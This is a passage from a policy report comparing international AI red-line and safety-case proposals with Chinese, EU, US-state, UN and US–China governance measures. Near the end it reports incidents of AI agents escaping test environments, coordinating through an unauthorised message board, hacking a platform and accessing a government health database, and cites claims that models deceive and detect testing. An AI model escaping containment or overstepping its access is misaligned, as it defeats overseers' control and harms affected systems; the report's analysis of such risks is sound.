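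China's rules may become stricter. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Lu describes the current requirements as modest for foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on). Reports also suggest that China may restrict access to its open-source models, though Arcesati cautions that the reason could be fear of losing technology to foreigners rather than fear of the models.

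China already requires developers to provide some evidence of safety before release, but for a different kind of harm. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to assess its safety, which Singer and colleagues say mainly means preventing politically sensitive content. Services that could influence public opinion must also register with the authorities. Under TC260's February 2024 requirements for the safety assessment, reviewers must check the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions and find at least 90% of them acceptable.

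The regulator already has a procedure in which the developer supplies evidence and the authorities can keep a product off the market. Extending it to the Beijing red lines would require new tests. It would also require a far stricter standard, because a model that gave usable help with a biological weapon in one answer out of ten would meet a 90% pass mark.

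## Influence on other governments and international bodies

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the ministers' session at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 about the Beijing red lines, ten weeks after the scientists agreed on them. Tse, who later signed the Shanghai statement, said Bengio and other leading scientists had settled on five red lines, including deception and autonomous replication. According to Concordia AI's published transcript, he also proposed measures for models that cross a threshold, such as further safety research and human oversight "until proven safe".

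When the summit ended, 27 countries, not including China, promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The risks listed in their joint statement include deception and autonomous replication "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing red line uses the similar phrase "without explicit human approval and assistance", so whoever drafted the ministers' text may well have read it. Tse's speech is a less likely source, because diplomats usually settle such texts before ministers arrive. The ministers also wrote of "replication and adaptation", a term METR's founders were already using in 2023.

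Companies also made promises at the summit. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them and gives examples. If it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is similar to Russell's "full stop", except that the company assesses the remaining risk. The companies also promised to "demonstrate" how they had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework, but having such a policy doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

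### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union has come closest to requiring the safety case that the Venice statement calls for. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply.

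A developer that follows the code sets risk tiers in advance and decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety. It must consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions that would invalidate the justification. The Venice statement called for automated checks for conditions of this kind.

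However, the code doesn't require the justification to be quantitative, or strong enough to convince the scientific community. The developer chooses its own tiers and doesn't have to wait for approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can reject a weak argument, but probably only after people have started using the model. Companies that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, still have to comply with the Act in some other way.

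California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 13 days after the Venice statement came out. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut the model down completely. Bengio, Hinton and Russell publicly supported it.

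Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had just signed the Venice statement, yet the group's report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed this advice and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and it bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it sets no limit on the risk itself, so a company could in principle report a high risk honestly and still release the model.

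The penalties also differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the European maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

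In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The federal government does test models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department set up in 2025 to work with companies through voluntary agreements.

| Measure | Disclosure | Testing before release | Justified claim that the risk is acceptable | Approval before release |
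|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement, for comparison | To auditors and authorities | Yes | High-confidence safety case above a threshold | States "could require" it |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Published framework | Promised | Company decides, by its own thresholds | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, for developers that follow the code | No |
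| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published framework and risk summaries | As the company's own framework provides | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | As the company's own framework provides | No | No |
| CAISI, as set up in 2025 | No general duty | By voluntary agreement | No | No |

### Who cites the dialogues

Several organisations mention IDAIS by name in their publications, but that doesn't mean they have adopted its demands. The ITU cites the Oxford and Beijing statements as examples of expert dialogues that "have informed" later official negotiations, but doesn't specify which ones. Its source is a 2025 paper on promising topics for US–China dialogues, which seems a weak basis for a claim about what diplomats have already used.

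AGORA's copy of the Venice statement makes the text easier for officials to find, but AGORA also archives many proposals that no government has adopted.

The OECD.AI post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* goes further by citing IDAIS and arguing that developers should have to prove compliance in advance. But it has a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the OECD's, so a government's membership in the OECD does not mean it has endorsed them.

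The post also distinguishes between prohibited *uses* of AI and prohibited *behaviours* of AI systems. A ban on social scoring restricts what people may do with a system, even if it can score them, while a ban on helping with biological weapons would require developers to build systems that refuse to help whatever a user tries. Most red lines that governments have adopted concern uses, which regulators can enforce by punishing the user. The IDAIS red lines mostly concern what the system itself can or will do, so the signatories wanted evidence from developers before release. The growing number of official red lines therefore overstates how close governments are to the IDAIS position.

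### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign led by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It had more than 200 prominent signatories at launch and later more than 300, including 15 Nobel and Turing Prize winners.

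The campaign's website cites the IDAIS Beijing statement as evidence of scientific consensus, and credits Chinese and American scientists with the red line on self-replication. All four founders of IDAIS signed the call, as did Zhipu, under its new name, Z.ai. But the campaign traces another principle, that people must be able to shut down a system they can't control, to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which predate the Oxford statement by five years.

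Senior people from companies that had no signatories in the first four dialogues also signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, and the call was easier to sign than the Beijing statement because it endorses no specific red lines and doesn't mention a burden of proof. Wiener also signed, as did Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Their signatures show sympathy with the campaign, but both had already done most of their work on those laws.

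The organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months and report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at each. This is some evidence of agreement, though the organisers presumably influenced the agenda and the guest lists. At the London session in December 2025, participants discussed requiring safety cases when models pass certain capability levels, much as the Venice signatories had. They also worried that capabilities might grow too fast to leave time for a robust safety case. According to The Future Society, participants did not fully agree on the specific red lines, and they considered US–China coordination a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control.

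The campaign suggested that states endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. The United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance could then refine them in July, and either the General Assembly or a group of ministers could start treaty negotiations by December. But the campaign's own account of its progress mentions only a workshop during the Delhi summit, not an endorsement by states.

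The UN dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July, with a second session planned for May 2027. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Child Safety Pledge, which would require developers to prove that systems accessible to children are safe, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. He pointed out that society doesn't let medicine reach a child until it has been proved safe. The Beijing signatories wanted the same burden of proof, but for catastrophic risks. A pledge also has less force than a law.

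In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Two weeks later, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for three things:

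- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

These proposals resemble the Venice scheme more than anything else heads of government had signed together, but the leaders did not mention safety cases or red lines. They used the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, which leaves open who would enforce the testing, and they asked states only to "explore" the institution.

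The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China did not join the call. Britain and France were not on the original list either, but France arranged a Security Council briefing on frontier AI two days later. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

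Trump had been blunter the day before, telling the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The red lines campaign lists Vice President Vance among the politicians who have supported binding international guardrails. If he did, his view was very different from the administration's position at the UN.

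The last major meeting before the campaign's deadline was a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, five weeks before red lines were supposed to be in place. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and the summit's call to action included a request for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the UN Secretary-General asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. This framework would be broader than the red lines and would arrive much later.

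Guterres told the Security Council the next day that countries need common baselines for frontier systems, shared ways to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments held their makers to account. The IDAIS signatories have made similar comparisons. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to persuade states to act.

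### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments, whose companies build most frontier models, preferred to deal with each other directly. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the proposal.

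Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both but called them an AI channel and an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the dialogue's name doesn't show that the talks concern machines far more capable than people. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

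In November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. This part of the talks is the most relevant to the IDAIS demand. If the two governments agreed on how to assess a model, each would have more reason to trust the other's results, but they could agree on a test without requiring anyone to pass it.

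Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting.

The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The word "involved" could mean very little, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour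 on a system's advice is involved in every decision but has only 36 seconds for each.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more decisions but calls only for human involvement, which is weaker than control. Both concern how governments use AI, so either government could comply without developers having to prove anything about their systems.

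These contacts fall well short of the Venice proposals, since they include no registration, safety cases or international body. The incident channel would help with emergencies, which the Venice signatories also wanted states to prepare for. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing. Under the Venice scheme, the company would have needed to show convincingly that this wouldn't happen before training the model further or releasing it.

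Even as a warning system, the channel has gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* points out that public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government decides for itself whether an incident is serious enough to report, and may keep quiet about one that would embarrass a leading company or reveal a secret capability. The Venice signatories wanted methods to verify such declarations, but neither government has announced any for the channel.

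The official announcements of the dialogue and the channel don't credit IDAIS. Participants may still have given officials useful ideas in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### Other explanations for the similarities

Companies had adopted much of what governments later asked for. METR's original *Common Elements* report identifies three published company policies with the main features of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, a month before the Oxford meeting, OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit. The summit mostly persuaded other companies to promise something similar, and SB 53 then made publishing such a framework a legal requirement.

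Company policies appear to have influenced the Seoul commitments, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act more than the IDAIS statements did. None of the three texts contains the parts of the IDAIS proposals that company policies lack, such as a regulator whom the developer must satisfy before release, approval by independent experts, and a quantitative safety case. The bills that would have restricted releases came closer, but one governor vetoed such a bill and another signed one only after an agreement to remove the restriction.

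The EU's code of practice is harder to explain this way, because it requires developers to justify their judgement to a regulator. Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation that helped write the code, and the Commission announced his appointment two weeks after the Venice statement came out. He may well have brought ideas from Venice to the working group. But he had called for stronger regulation of AI before IDAIS existed, and would probably have argued for much the same rules without it.

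The influence of the dialogues is particularly difficult to separate from that of Bengio's other work. He chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and he told the Geneva dialogue that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested. IDAIS signatories have also contributed to the Singapore Consensus and to the ideas behind British research funding for guaranteed-safe AI. A government could therefore hear the same argument from many of the same people through several apparently separate bodies. Cuéllar's role in California shows that involving a signatory doesn't guarantee that the signatories' demands will be adopted.

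Incidents explain the timing of the 2026 statements better than company policies or shared membership do. The leaders' call begins with AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". According to the Center on International Cooperation, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after the call came out, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed it, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

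But the incidents don't explain why the leaders chose testing before release, independent evaluation and an international institution over other remedies, such as stricter liability or a temporary ban on autonomous agents. The scientists had recommended all three remedies years earlier. IDAIS may have helped to make these proposals familiar, though it wasn't the first to suggest them. For example, the leaders of OpenAI had proposed an international inspection agency for the most powerful AI systems in May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting.
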